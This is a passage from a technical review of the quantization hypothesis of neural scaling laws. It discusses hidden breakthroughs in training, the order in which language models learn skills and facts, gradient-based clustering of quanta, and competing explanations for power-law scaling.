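These experiments show that all-or-nothing outcomes can occur in transformers even without a harsh scoring rule. It is less clear how common they are in ordinary language modelling. In the Qwen experiment, the distribution of loss on the training data across the 80 models had a single smooth peak, while the distribution of MMLU loss was split. Many discrete skills could average out to a single peak, but gradual learning would also produce one.

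### Breakthroughs under a smooth average

If a token is polygenic, a single smooth loss curve may hide the jumps from its separate quanta. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for separating these jumps.

Training moves a network's parameters in many directions at once, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the parameters. For each direction, POLCA estimates how much the movement along it changed the loss on each token. If an update moves the parameters by 0.1 units in a direction where the loss on a token falls by 3 bits per unit, POLCA attributes a reduction of about 0.3 bits to that direction. (The full method also corrects for curvature.) Adding up these estimates over training gives a separate loss curve for each token and direction.

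Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a transformer with three layers and 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 answer tokens through training. Every 200 steps, they chose a direction in which the loss curved most strongly, for a total of 50 directions. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose. Within each remaining direction, they dropped the tokens whose loss rose, which on average removed almost half of them. They then clustered the remaining tokens by the shape of their loss curves.

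The ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but did not distinguish the digits that required carrying a 1. Splitting the loss by direction made it possible to distinguish them. The researchers also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", which they defined as a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| How the researchers split each token's loss | Carries in the cluster with the highest share | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
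|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 51% | 0% |
| By individual parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| By random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| By directions of strong curvature | 97% | 35.5% |

The comparison with random directions is important because any method that splits a smooth curve into enough pieces might turn up a few strange ones. Random directions produced few hidden breakthroughs, so the choice of direction mattered. But they isolated carries nearly as well as the chosen directions did, so finding a cluster that matches a recognisable skill is not in itself evidence of a breakthrough.

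A more serious problem with the 35.5 per cent figure is that the formula for the start of a breakthrough finds the moment when a curve's slope changes most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. The count shows that many of these curves changed pace late in training, after the average loss had flattened, but not how sharply they changed. The plotted examples do include some sudden drops that are not visible in the ordinary loss curves.

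The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter transformer on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for instance, contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of the curves in this cluster again dropped suddenly where the ordinary loss was smooth.

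Along one direction, the loss on one cluster fell when the loss on another rose. One cluster contained noun phrases that rename something just mentioned, and the other contained phrases that looked similar but were, for example, items in a list. The decreases were generally larger than the increases. This kind of trade-off also appeared when induction heads made "Mrs Potter" harder to predict. The quantization model does not account for it, because it assumes that learning a quantum never makes any prediction worse.

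These results make the polygenic reading more plausible by showing that a smooth loss on one token can hide changes that happen at different times. But they come from small networks. POLCA needs frequent snapshots and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledged that both would be hard to get for larger models.

### What would have to be discrete?

A sudden drop in loss need not mean that anything sudden happened inside the network. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed this with single parity puzzles of the kind that later made up the 500-puzzle task. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then collapsed, but training had been gradually strengthening the network's response to the relevant bits throughout the plateau, with hardly any effect on the loss. The network was not searching at random until it hit on the answer, although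 the loss curve looked that way.

So even in the standard example of discrete learning, the internal change was gradual. Whether this contradicts QH1 depends on what "discrete" means. It could mean that a network's parameters change suddenly, which is false for these puzzles. It could mean that performance changes suddenly, which is true for them but depends on the task as well as the network. Or it could mean that finished networks either have a skill or lack it, with few in between. In this last sense, learning can be discrete even if each skill develops gradually, provided that training rarely stops partway through.

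The last meaning seems to fit the quantization model best, because the model describes a network by listing the quanta it has learned. Under this meaning, the seed experiments are also more relevant than a steep training curve. Minniti and colleagues add the condition that each input either requires a quantum or does not. They caution that it is unclear how far the discrete picture extends to complex skills, which may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines. Testing such skills would require looking for quanta inside a network, which is difficult while researchers have no agreed definition of a mechanism.

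In his 2026 essay, Michaud conceded that no clean experiment could now falsify the quanta hypothesis. The evidence above suggests why. If the loss on a token falls gradually, a defender can call the token polygenic. If runs with different seeds disagree, they may have learned different quanta. If the internal change is slow, the quantum may count as learned only once it starts to help. Each explanation is reasonable and has at least one example to support it, but together they can account for almost any loss curve.

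Under Michaud's fallback, the weak quanta hypothesis, a task like language modelling still splits into subtasks whose importance follows a power law, but networks learn only some of them discretely. Scaling would still be smooth, since the exponent in Nam and colleagues' analysis did not depend on how abruptly networks learn each skill. A mixture of suddenly and gradually learned subtasks would also give the same exponent, if the proportions were the same among more and less important subtasks.

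Under the weak version, a list of what a network has and hasn't learned wouldn't fully describe it. For subtasks that networks learn gradually, the description would also have to include how well the network has learned each one, so two networks with the same skills could still differ in ability.

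## Are skills learned in order of how often they are needed?

QH2 is the hypothesis that networks learn the most useful skills first and that larger networks learn more skills in the same order. It could be true even if networks learn each skill gradually. If every skill brings the same benefit each time a network uses it, the most useful skills are the ones needed most often. Networks learned the parity puzzles roughly in order of frequency, but those puzzles were artificial and all equally hard.

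To test QH2 on a language model, researchers have to know how often the training text requires a skill. Nobody knows how to count this for a skill like recognising irony, but it is easier for facts. A researcher can count the documents in the training data that mention both the band Oasis and the venue of its first show, then ask the model where Oasis first played.

### Common facts and rare facts

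Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that language models answer a factual question more accurately when more training documents are relevant to it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) recounts that accuracy on rare facts also rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling of the parameters raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Also in 2023, Mallen and colleagues found that models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that looking up a document helped when the model could not recall the fact.

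*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to 16 models' recall of scholarly references. The curve's input is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the model's size and the topic's frequency in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, models invent references from a template. In the middle, recall climbs steadily, and at the top it levels off. On this curve, a large model can recall a rare topic as well as a small model recalls a common one, which is close to what QH2 predicts. But the curve accounts for only about 60 per cent of the variation in recall, which leaves much that depends on something other than size and frequency.

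The S-shape may also explain a result that seems to conflict with QH2. *LMEnt* (2025) compares small models of different sizes, all trained on the same Wikipedia data. The larger ones were better at facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better at rarer facts. If small models are still at the bottom of the curve for rare facts, a modest increase in size won't help much.

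Rare facts matter because there are so many of them. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that when data has a long tail of rare categories, a learner must memorise single examples to be as accurate as possible. Suppose there are 10,000 rare categories, each making up one in 100,000 examples, so that together they account for a tenth of the data. In a training set of 100,000 examples, about 3,700 of these categories will appear exactly once. Those categories make up 3.7 per cent of future examples, and a learner that ignored every one-off as a possible mistake would learn nothing about them. Because it can't tell a mislabelled example from the only example of a rare category, it does best to memorise both. Feldman's argument explains why a network benefits from learning rarer and rarer skills, but it doesn't establish the order in which the network will learn them.

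### How far newer models have closed the gap

Some recent models still know more about popular subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata, with 200 entities in each of three bands of popularity. It measured recall, the proportion of the reference facts that a model produced. GPT-5.4's recall was 34 per cent in the lowest and middle bands and 47 per cent in the highest. DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 35 to 47 per cent, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed at about 9 per cent in all three. The test measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, which is only a rough guide to how often the entity appears in training text.

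Models that write out their reasoning before answering have somewhat narrowed the gap in recall between popular and rare facts. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. The leading models in the study could recall 10 to 20 per cent of facts only by reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would be right for every model and data set it covers, with larger gains for less capable models.

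Extra reasoning doesn't always help this much. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step added only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of quiz questions, though this model already reasons by default. Further training can widen the gap between popular and unpopular questions. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), models were rewarded for reasoning that agrees with a body of text. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on the most popular quarter of questions and 7.0 points on the least popular quarter.

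If a model can recall a fact only after reasoning, as in these results, the fact is in its parameters but doesn't help it predict the next token directly. In the quantization model, a quantum counts as learned only if it lowers the loss, so such a fact would still count as missing when the model has to answer at once. Models may therefore do better on direct questions about common facts partly because those facts are easier to retrieve, as well as because more of them are stored.

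### Skills that need other skills

Memorising one country's capital is about as hard as memorising another's, so frequency is a natural explanation for differences in recall. Skills vary much more in difficulty, and one may be almost impossible for a network to learn until it has learned others.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks on an artificial task in which some skills build on others. The networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of data to learn certain narrow skills, because learning the simpler skills in that data made the harder ones substantially faster to learn.

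Parity puzzles show why learning simpler skills first can help so much. There are about 160,000 ways to choose three bits out of 100, but about a quadrillion ways to choose twelve. A network learning the parity of twelve bits gets almost no useful signal until it has found nearly all of them. If it first learns four three-bit puzzles that together cover the same twelve bits, it can combine their results to get the answer.

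Frequency alone does not determine the order in which a network learns skills, because some skills have prerequisites. Training only on problems that need such a skill raises its use frequency to 100 per cent, which would be the fastest way to teach it if only frequency mattered. It can instead be the worst way, because the network never sees the easier problems that would make the hard one learnable.

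### Learning one skill after another

Learning one skill can affect when a network learns another, even if neither builds on the other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity puzzles, one ten times as frequent as the other. The quantization model's law for training steps implies that the rarer puzzle should take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. They called this the Domino effect.

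The effect depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill always produces small steps. SignGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Suppose a common skill pulls a parameter up with strength 0.9 and a rare skill pulls it down with strength 0.1. SignGD moves the parameter one full step up. Once the network has learned the common skill, only the weak downward pull remains, and SignGD moves the parameter one full step down. The network therefore learns the rare skill after the common one, but at full speed. Adam, the popular optimiser used in the puzzle experiment, falls between the two.

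Liu and colleagues described this competition with a simple equation. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network still lacks, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The rate at which it falls is proportional to

pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

where pᵢ is the frequency of the skill and N₀ represents wasted effort, for example from noise. With two skills of frequency 0.9 and 0.1 and no waste, the equation implies that the network will have learned 40 per cent of the rare skill by the time it has learned 99 per cent of the common one. It will reach 99 per cent of the rare skill after only 1.4 times as long. Under plain gradient descent, that would take nine times as long. The order is the same in both cases, but here the denominator shrinks as the network finishes the common skill, which speeds up the rare one.

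The Domino model is the extreme case, in which skill frequencies are so far apart that the network learns strictly one skill at a time. Each skill then takes equally long to learn once the network starts on it. This changes the predicted exponent for training steps but not the one for parameters.

| | Quantization model (skills learned in parallel) | Domino model (skills learned one at a time) |
|---|---|---|
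| Time until the network has learned skill n | proportional to n^(α+1) | proportional to n |
| Exponent for parameters | α | α |
| Exponent for training steps | α/(α+1) | α |
| Exponent for training steps at α = 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Exponent for training steps at α = 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.083 |

At α = 0.4, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.45 for training steps on the parity puzzles, much closer to the Domino prediction than to their own. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four settings of Adam. The exponent varied with the setting, and for the settings that performed best it tended to fall between the two predictions. At α = 0.083, the value inferred for the Pythia models, the predictions are so close that it would be hard to tell them apart from a loss curve.

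Results for other language models are ambiguous too. DeepMind's original fit for its Chinchilla models gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, while a later fit to the same results gave 0.34 and 0.37. Given a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original fit is closer to the quantization model, and the later one is closer to the Domino model. Liu and colleagues did not claim that the Domino model fully describes how language models scale.

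They also simulated networks with too few parameters to keep skills separate. In one, up to 100 skills shared ten parameters. The network never learned some skills and became worse than guessing at others, because learning a more frequent skill changed the shared parameters in ways that hurt its performance on them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a similar finding for facts in language models, where popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge. Whether a network learns a rare skill can therefore depend on both the skill's frequency and which other skills use the same parameters.

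Interference between skills might be limited if their frequencies differ enough. Nam and colleagues speculated that a network updates the parameters useful for frequent skills much faster, so it learns skills in separate stages and they hardly interact. This could explain why their simplified model, which treats skills as independent, predicted a real network's behaviour fairly well.

### Do different models learn in the same order?

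QH2 also implies that language models trained on similar data should learn the same skills in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests this with 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

The researchers tested ten models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 snapshots of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. In the main comparison, a model counted as having learned a task at the first snapshot where it got more than 80 per cent of the answers exactly right. The models learned copying first, then other simple text operations, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning were among the last tasks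 they learned.

The rank correlation between two such orders is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. But when the researchers required each model to reach a fixed fraction of its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. They suggested that a weak model can reach a relative threshold early without being good at the task. For example, a model whose accuracy never rises above 10 per cent passes the halfway point at 5 per cent.

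Fixed thresholds could also exaggerate the agreement. For every model, a one-letter answer is easier to get exactly right than a long word spelled backwards. The researchers also ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, which increases the agreement between models that fail at the same tasks.

The fact that models learn skills in a similar order is not direct evidence that frequency determines the order. Amber and Crystal, the two LLM360 models, were trained on very different mixtures of text, with Crystal's oriented towards code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. Perhaps the tasks were similarly frequent in both mixtures, or perhaps some tasks are harder than others for any transformer. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart without counting how often each skill is needed in each mixture.

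The composite tasks give clearer evidence of dependence between skills. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite no earlier than the tasks it combines. In 19 cases they learned it before one of its components, and in three before both. All three involved giving the first letter of something, possibly because a model can guess the first letter of a word without being able to produce the whole word. The 54 cases include ties. Snapshots were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so a model could learn a composite and its components between one snapshot and the next.

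Knowing the components of a composite task is also not enough to predict when a model will learn the task. The researchers predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that produced similar internal activity in the model. The average error was about 11 percentage points of accuracy when they used all the other tasks, but 24 when they used only simple ones. This suggests that a model also has to learn how to chain operations together.

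### Demand divided by difficulty

Minniti and colleagues proposed a rule that combines frequency with dependence between skills. Under this rule, the network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, among those whose prerequisites are in place. The demand for a quantum is the fraction of examples that require it, which corresponds to its use frequency. Its conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn, given what the network has already learned.

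They derived the rule from gradient descent in three steps.

1. Every example that requires the quantum pushes the parameters towards building it, while the other examples push in no consistent direction. If p is the demand and s the average push from an example that requires the quantum, the progress per training step is proportional to p × s.
2. If d is the total progress the network needs before the quantum works reliably, learning takes a time proportional to d/(p × s).
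3. The conditional complexity κ is defined as d/s. The learning time is therefore proportional to κ/p, and the quantum with the highest p/κ comes first.

Suppose one quantum has a demand of 2 per cent and a conditional complexity of 10, and another has a demand of 1 per cent and a conditional complexity of 2. The network learns the second first, even though it is needed half as often, because its ratio of demand to complexity is higher. These ratios can also change during training. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing x⁸, which may be hard to learn directly but is much easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so an optimiser like Adam could change the learning times.

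When puzzles are equally complex and independent, the rule reduces to QH2. Minniti and colleagues tested this case with the 64 parity puzzles whose separate drops averaged out to a smooth curve. The network strongly tended to learn more frequent puzzles earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a puzzle's frequency and its learning time. In four repeat runs, with new starting parameters or with the frequencies assigned to different puzzles, the correlation ranged from −0.77 to −0.63. Frequency therefore strongly influenced the order but did not fully determine it, even among puzzles of the same formal difficulty.

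The researchers next arranged puzzles in two levels. The answer to each child puzzle combined the answer to a parent puzzle with the parity of a few other bits. A network could learn the parent first and reuse its answer, or learn the child directly as one larger puzzle. The researchers varied only how often the child questions appeared relative to the parent questions. There were 96 parent-child pairs across three runs. When child questions were 1.1 times as frequent as parent questions, the networks never learned the child first. At twice the frequency, they learned the child first in 7 pairs, and at five times the frequency, in 73.

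At a ratio of five, the loss also fitted better with the networks solving the child puzzles without using the parent's answer. A skill that looks like a prerequisite to the task's designer may therefore be only a convenient first step, which networks skip if the data gives them enough practice on the harder skill.

In a deeper hierarchy of 60 puzzles, each additional level increased the learning time by only about 14 per cent after the researchers accounted for frequency. This effect was much weaker than in the experiments by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, where some skills could require broader training. One likely reason is that a network could make partial progress on these child puzzles by finding only some of the relevant bits, whereas doing so makes almost no progress on the parity of twelve bits.

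Minniti and colleagues have not tested their rule on natural language or on a large language model, although they saw a pattern consistent with it in a small transformer that learned to write numbers out in words. Applying the rule to a language model would require a measure of conditional complexity that doesn't rely on learning times. Otherwise, researchers could explain any exception by saying that a frequent skill learned late must have been complex.

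For skills of similar difficulty, frequency is a good guide to the order of learning, and in language models this is clearest for facts. For skills in general, a partial order is more plausible than a single sequence. Some skills have to come before others, while the order of the rest depends on the data, the optimiser and what the network already knows. Two networks could therefore learn the same number of quanta but not the same ones, so ranking models on a single scale would not fully describe what they have learned.

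## Does the power law come from how often skills are used?

QH3, the hypothesis that use frequencies follow a power law, is more about the training data than the network. Researchers can estimate how often a fact is used by counting relevant documents. To test QH3 for skills in general, they first need a list of quanta and then a count of the tokens that use each one.

### Sorting tokens by their gradients

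Michaud and colleagues tried to produce such a list automatically, with a method they called Quanta Discovery from Gradients. The gradient on a token shows how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss on that token. If a model uses the same circuit to predict two tokens, both losses should be sensitive to that circuit's parameters and not to unrelated ones, so similar gradients are a rough sign of a shared mechanism.

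1. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means that it gave the right token a probability above about 90 per cent. A model that fails on a token may have no mechanism for predicting it, and the researchers guessed that well-predicted tokens were more likely to be monogenic.
2. They computed the gradient for each token, using only the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers. They left out the embedding and output parameters, which may reflect the words themselves more than the computation between them.
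3. They compared every pair of gradients by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two gradients and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, as when they involve entirely different parameters.
4. They converted the angles into similarities between 0 and 1 and applied spectral clustering. This procedure treats the similarities as links of varying strength and divides the tokens into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The user has to choose the number of groups, and the researchers used 400 when they inspected the results.

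One group contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. The correct tokens were various numbers, so the method had not just grouped identical answers. Another contained line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width, where the model has to predict when a line will end. Many groups were coherent, though not all. In most, the token to be predicted was always the same, usually for a recognisable reason. Applied to a small model trained on simple stories, the method produced a group of commas that follow phrases like "all of a sudden".

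### A slope with wide margins

If QH3 is true and the groups correspond to quanta, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law too. On a chart of size against rank with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08, based on the parameter exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. They did not know how many quanta the model had, so they repeated the clustering with many numbers of groups and measured the slope of the outer edge of the resulting curves, which was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

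The researchers estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the two numbers are compatible. But a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about five times as many quanta if α is 0.44 and about 33 million times as many if it is 0.04.

They also tried the method on the parity puzzles, where they had set the true slope to −1.4. The method gave about −1.1, which is too shallow by 0.3, although the task divides perfectly into separate skills. The Pythia slope was already steeper than expected, so correcting it for the same error would move it further from the prediction, to about −1.54. It is unknown whether the error is the same for language. In simulations with artificial gradients, the errors were around 0.2.

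The choice of tokens also limits the test. The researchers excluded tokens that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these were very common and the method grouped them poorly. This removed many uses of copying, probably one of the most frequently used skills. The sample also included only tokens that the smallest model already predicted well, so it provides little evidence about quanta that only larger models learn. Those quanta should determine how the loss falls as models grow.

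A slope near −1 also has a simpler explanation. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, and most groups involved a single predicted token, so sorting predictions by the next word, without considering the model's mechanisms, might give a similar result. If the groups had all been about the same size, that would have counted against QH3. But the measured slope is only weak support for the hypothesis, because it could reflect the frequencies of words rather than skills.

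### Do the exponents agree with one another?

In the quantization model, an exponent of α for parameters implies a smaller exponent of α/(α+1) for data. Researchers can test this part of the theory without finding any quanta.

DeepMind's original fit for the Chinchilla models came closer to this prediction than the later fit by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They noticed that DeepMind's margins of error were implausibly narrow for the number of models it had trained, so they reconstructed the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and fitted the same formula again.

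| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Predicted exponent for data | Measured exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Pythia models | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 (training steps) |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

In the refit and in the results of Kaplan and colleagues, the exponent for data is higher than the exponent for parameters, which the basic model rules out. The refit is closer to the Domino model's prediction of equal exponents. The exponents measured for Pythia are too low, but they come from snapshots taken during training, and a snapshot usually has a higher loss than a model whose training was planned to end at that point.

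Michaud and colleagues also looked at exponents from earlier scaling studies and judged them too messy overall to support or contradict the quantization model, although most results from one study had a lower exponent for data than for parameters, as the model requires.

The table's first two rows and last two rows show a larger discrepancy, with the exponent for parameters about four times as high in the Chinchilla fits. One reason is that Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss, while DeepMind's formula includes a separate term for the irreducible part. The quantization model is about the reducible loss, so the Chinchilla exponents should be the relevant ones. With those exponents, the expected slope for the gradient groups would have been about −1.34 instead of −1.08. The measured slope of −1.24 lies between the two, so it would have counted as agreement either way.

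### Parameters and data together

In the basic model, a network learns as many quanta as its parameters or its data allow, whichever number is smaller. Suppose a network has room for 1,000 quanta and its training data contains enough examples to learn 2,000. It learns 1,000, and doubling the data would not increase that number.

Real networks behave differently. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million different tokens. They let the models pass over the same text many times and tuned the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations. With 100 million tokens, larger networks had a lower loss, so according to the basic model, the smallest network was limited by its size and more data should not have helped it. Yet according to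 the researchers' best-fitting formula, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the smallest network's loss by about 0.26 nats.

DeepMind's Chinchilla formula is wrong in the opposite way. It adds separate terms for parameters and data, which implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for models of every size. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the benefit grew with model size, and their formula gives a benefit of about 0.44 nats for the largest model.

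A joint law based on Michaud's 2026 essay falls between these extremes. Let n₁ be the number of quanta that the parameters would allow with unlimited data, and n₂ the number that the data would allow with unlimited parameters. The number learned, n, is then given by

1/n = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

If both limits are 1,000, the network learns 500 quanta. If its size would allow 10,000, it learns 909. More of either resource always helps, but the scarcer one matters more. Written in terms of the number of parameters N and the number of different training tokens U, the law is

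L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where E is the irreducible loss, and the researchers fit A, B, E and α to the data.

Xu and colleagues compared this "Quanta" law with the Chinchilla formula and with one by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), which gives less weight to repeated data and excess parameters. They also proposed a fourth formula, SoftQ, which generalises the Quanta law by adding one number that sets how sharply the network switches from being limited by one resource to being limited by the other. They also tested all four on an independent set of training runs by Kim and colleagues. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in nats.

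| Formula | Numbers to fit | Error on all 20 models | Error in predicting the 400-million-token models from the others | Error on the runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law fits better than both older formulas in every comparison, with fewer adjustable parameters. This is the theory's best quantitative result on language models so far, although the models are small by current standards. SoftQ fits better still, but the theory does not predict how sharp the switch should be. The fitted sharpness was 0.80 for one set of runs and 1.45 for the other, on a scale where 1 gives the Quanta law and very large values give the basic model.

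The fitted values of α are harder to reconcile with QH3. For the Quanta law, α was 0.14 on the researchers' own runs and 0.50 on those by Kim and colleagues; for SoftQ, it was 0.14 and 0.59. Both sets of models were trained on text from the same collection, so each skill's frequency of use should have been about the same. The estimated irreducible loss also changed, from about 0.3 nats to 2.4 for SoftQ. Over a limited range of sizes, a slow decline towards a low floor looks much like a fast decline towards a high one. A formula can therefore predict the loss well even if its fit doesn't reveal the distribution of skills.

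### Power laws without a list of skills

Several theories derive scaling laws without assuming that networks learn discrete skills. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) assume that natural data varies in far fewer independent ways than its raw format allows. A photograph may have a million pixels, but most combinations of pixel values never occur. Realistic images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images.

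On this view, a network approximates a smooth function on the manifold by dividing it into small regions and using a simple formula in each. In one dimension, this means approximating a curve with straight segments. Doubling the number of segments halves their length, which reduces the gap between segment and curve to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. On a manifold of dimension d, halving the width of the regions in every direction takes 2^d times as many regions. If the number of regions is proportional to the number of parameters N, the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then correspond to a dimension of about 53.

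This theory attributes slow progress to the many directions in which data can vary, and it does not assume that some skills are rare. It suits tasks in which similar inputs have similar answers better than it suits isolated facts, since a network cannot work out a country's capital by interpolating between the capitals of its neighbours.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) developed a theory of kernel regression, a method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Very wide neural networks can behave in nearly the same way. The function to be learned can be written as a sum of fixed patterns called eigenmodes, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The less the method's measure of similarity emphasises a mode, the more examples the method needs to learn it. If the contributions of successive modes fall off as a power law, so does the error from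 the modes not yet learned.

The arithmetic is almost the same as for quanta, since in both theories the loss is the sum of a long tail. But an eigenmode typically contributes a little to the answer on many inputs, and the method learns each one gradually, so a mode doesn't have to correspond to anything a person would call a skill. The theory also assumes that the measure of similarity stays fixed during training, so it can't describe a network that builds a new circuit, such as an induction head.

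*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a third account. Ziming Liu, a co-author, also worked on the quantization model. Networks represent properties of the text, called features, as directions in their internal activity. They can represent more features than they have dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause errors because activating one feature partly activates others.

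The squared overlap between two random directions in a space of m dimensions is on average 1/m, so doubling the width of the network halves this interference. Liu, Liu and Gore found in a small artificial model that when superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When superposition was weak, the network left out the rarest features, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. The weak case closely resembles the quantization model.

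They argued that real language models are in the strong case, since their losses also fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. If developers increase depth along with width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, so the exponent for parameters should be about 1/3. Both Chinchilla fits are close to that, whereas the quantization model has to take α from the data. However, interference explains the effect of network size but not the effect of data.

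Learning in discrete steps can also produce power-law scaling without power-law skill frequencies. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) describes training as a random walk between internal algorithms, each a different way of doing the whole task. To reach a better algorithm, the network may first have to pass through worse ones, and the expected wait grows exponentially with how much worse they are. Scaling laws then follow from the statistics of the walk. But Gokhale chose the rates of movement between algorithms to be consistent with how networks are known to perform, so the power laws are unsurprising.

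The manifold and discrete-skill explanations may both be right, for different data. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), Brill modelled a data set with percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed links join points into clusters. Links connect data points that are similar enough for a network to generalise from one to the other. Near the critical density of links, the data forms separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and learning them one by one resembles learning quanta. With more links, most of the data joins into one giant cluster, and the network's task is to approximate a function on a manifold. This model gives QH3 a possible origin, because the power law of cluster sizes follows from how the links form and doesn't have to be assumed.

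### A power law from the rules of a game

In board games, researchers know where the power law of frequencies comes from and can change it. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a system that learns games by playing against itself. AlphaZero's playing strength grows as a power of its network's parameter count, at least over some range of sizes.

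"AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law" found that the board positions in AlphaZero's games follow Zipf's law, largely because of how games branch. Suppose a game offers seven moves at every turn and both players move at random. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the seven positions after one move occurs in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in one game in 49. The 57th most common position (1 + 7 + 49 = 57) therefore has a frequency of 1/49, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. In real games, the rules and the players' choices smooth these steps in frequency, bringing the plot closer to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

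The researchers then varied the randomness of trained agents' moves in the game Connect Four. This changed how often positions occurred, and the exponent relating playing strength to network size changed too. They compared only settings that did not reduce the agents' chance of picking the best move. The result is more informative than a correlation between two fixed exponents because the researchers changed the frequencies. But they did so only after training, so the experiment changed the positions on which the agents were tested, not what the agents had learned. The relation between the exponents was also curved, whereas the quantization model predicts a straight line.

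Agents predicted the outcome better from common positions than from rare ones, as the theory implies. Common positions come early in the game and are harder to evaluate (a conventional solver needed exponentially more time for them), so frequency mattered more than difficulty here. But the loss on individual positions rose smoothly with frequency rank, while the theory implies a step between positions that an agent has learned and positions that it hasn't. Neumann and Gros suggested that board positions are not independent quanta, which seems right, since one skill can help in thousands of positions. If so, the frequencies of positions are weak evidence about the frequencies of skills.

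In checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, agents above a certain size became weaker. Many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are among the most common. The larger agents did better on these positions but worse on early ones that matter more for winning. What is most common is therefore not always the most useful to learn first.

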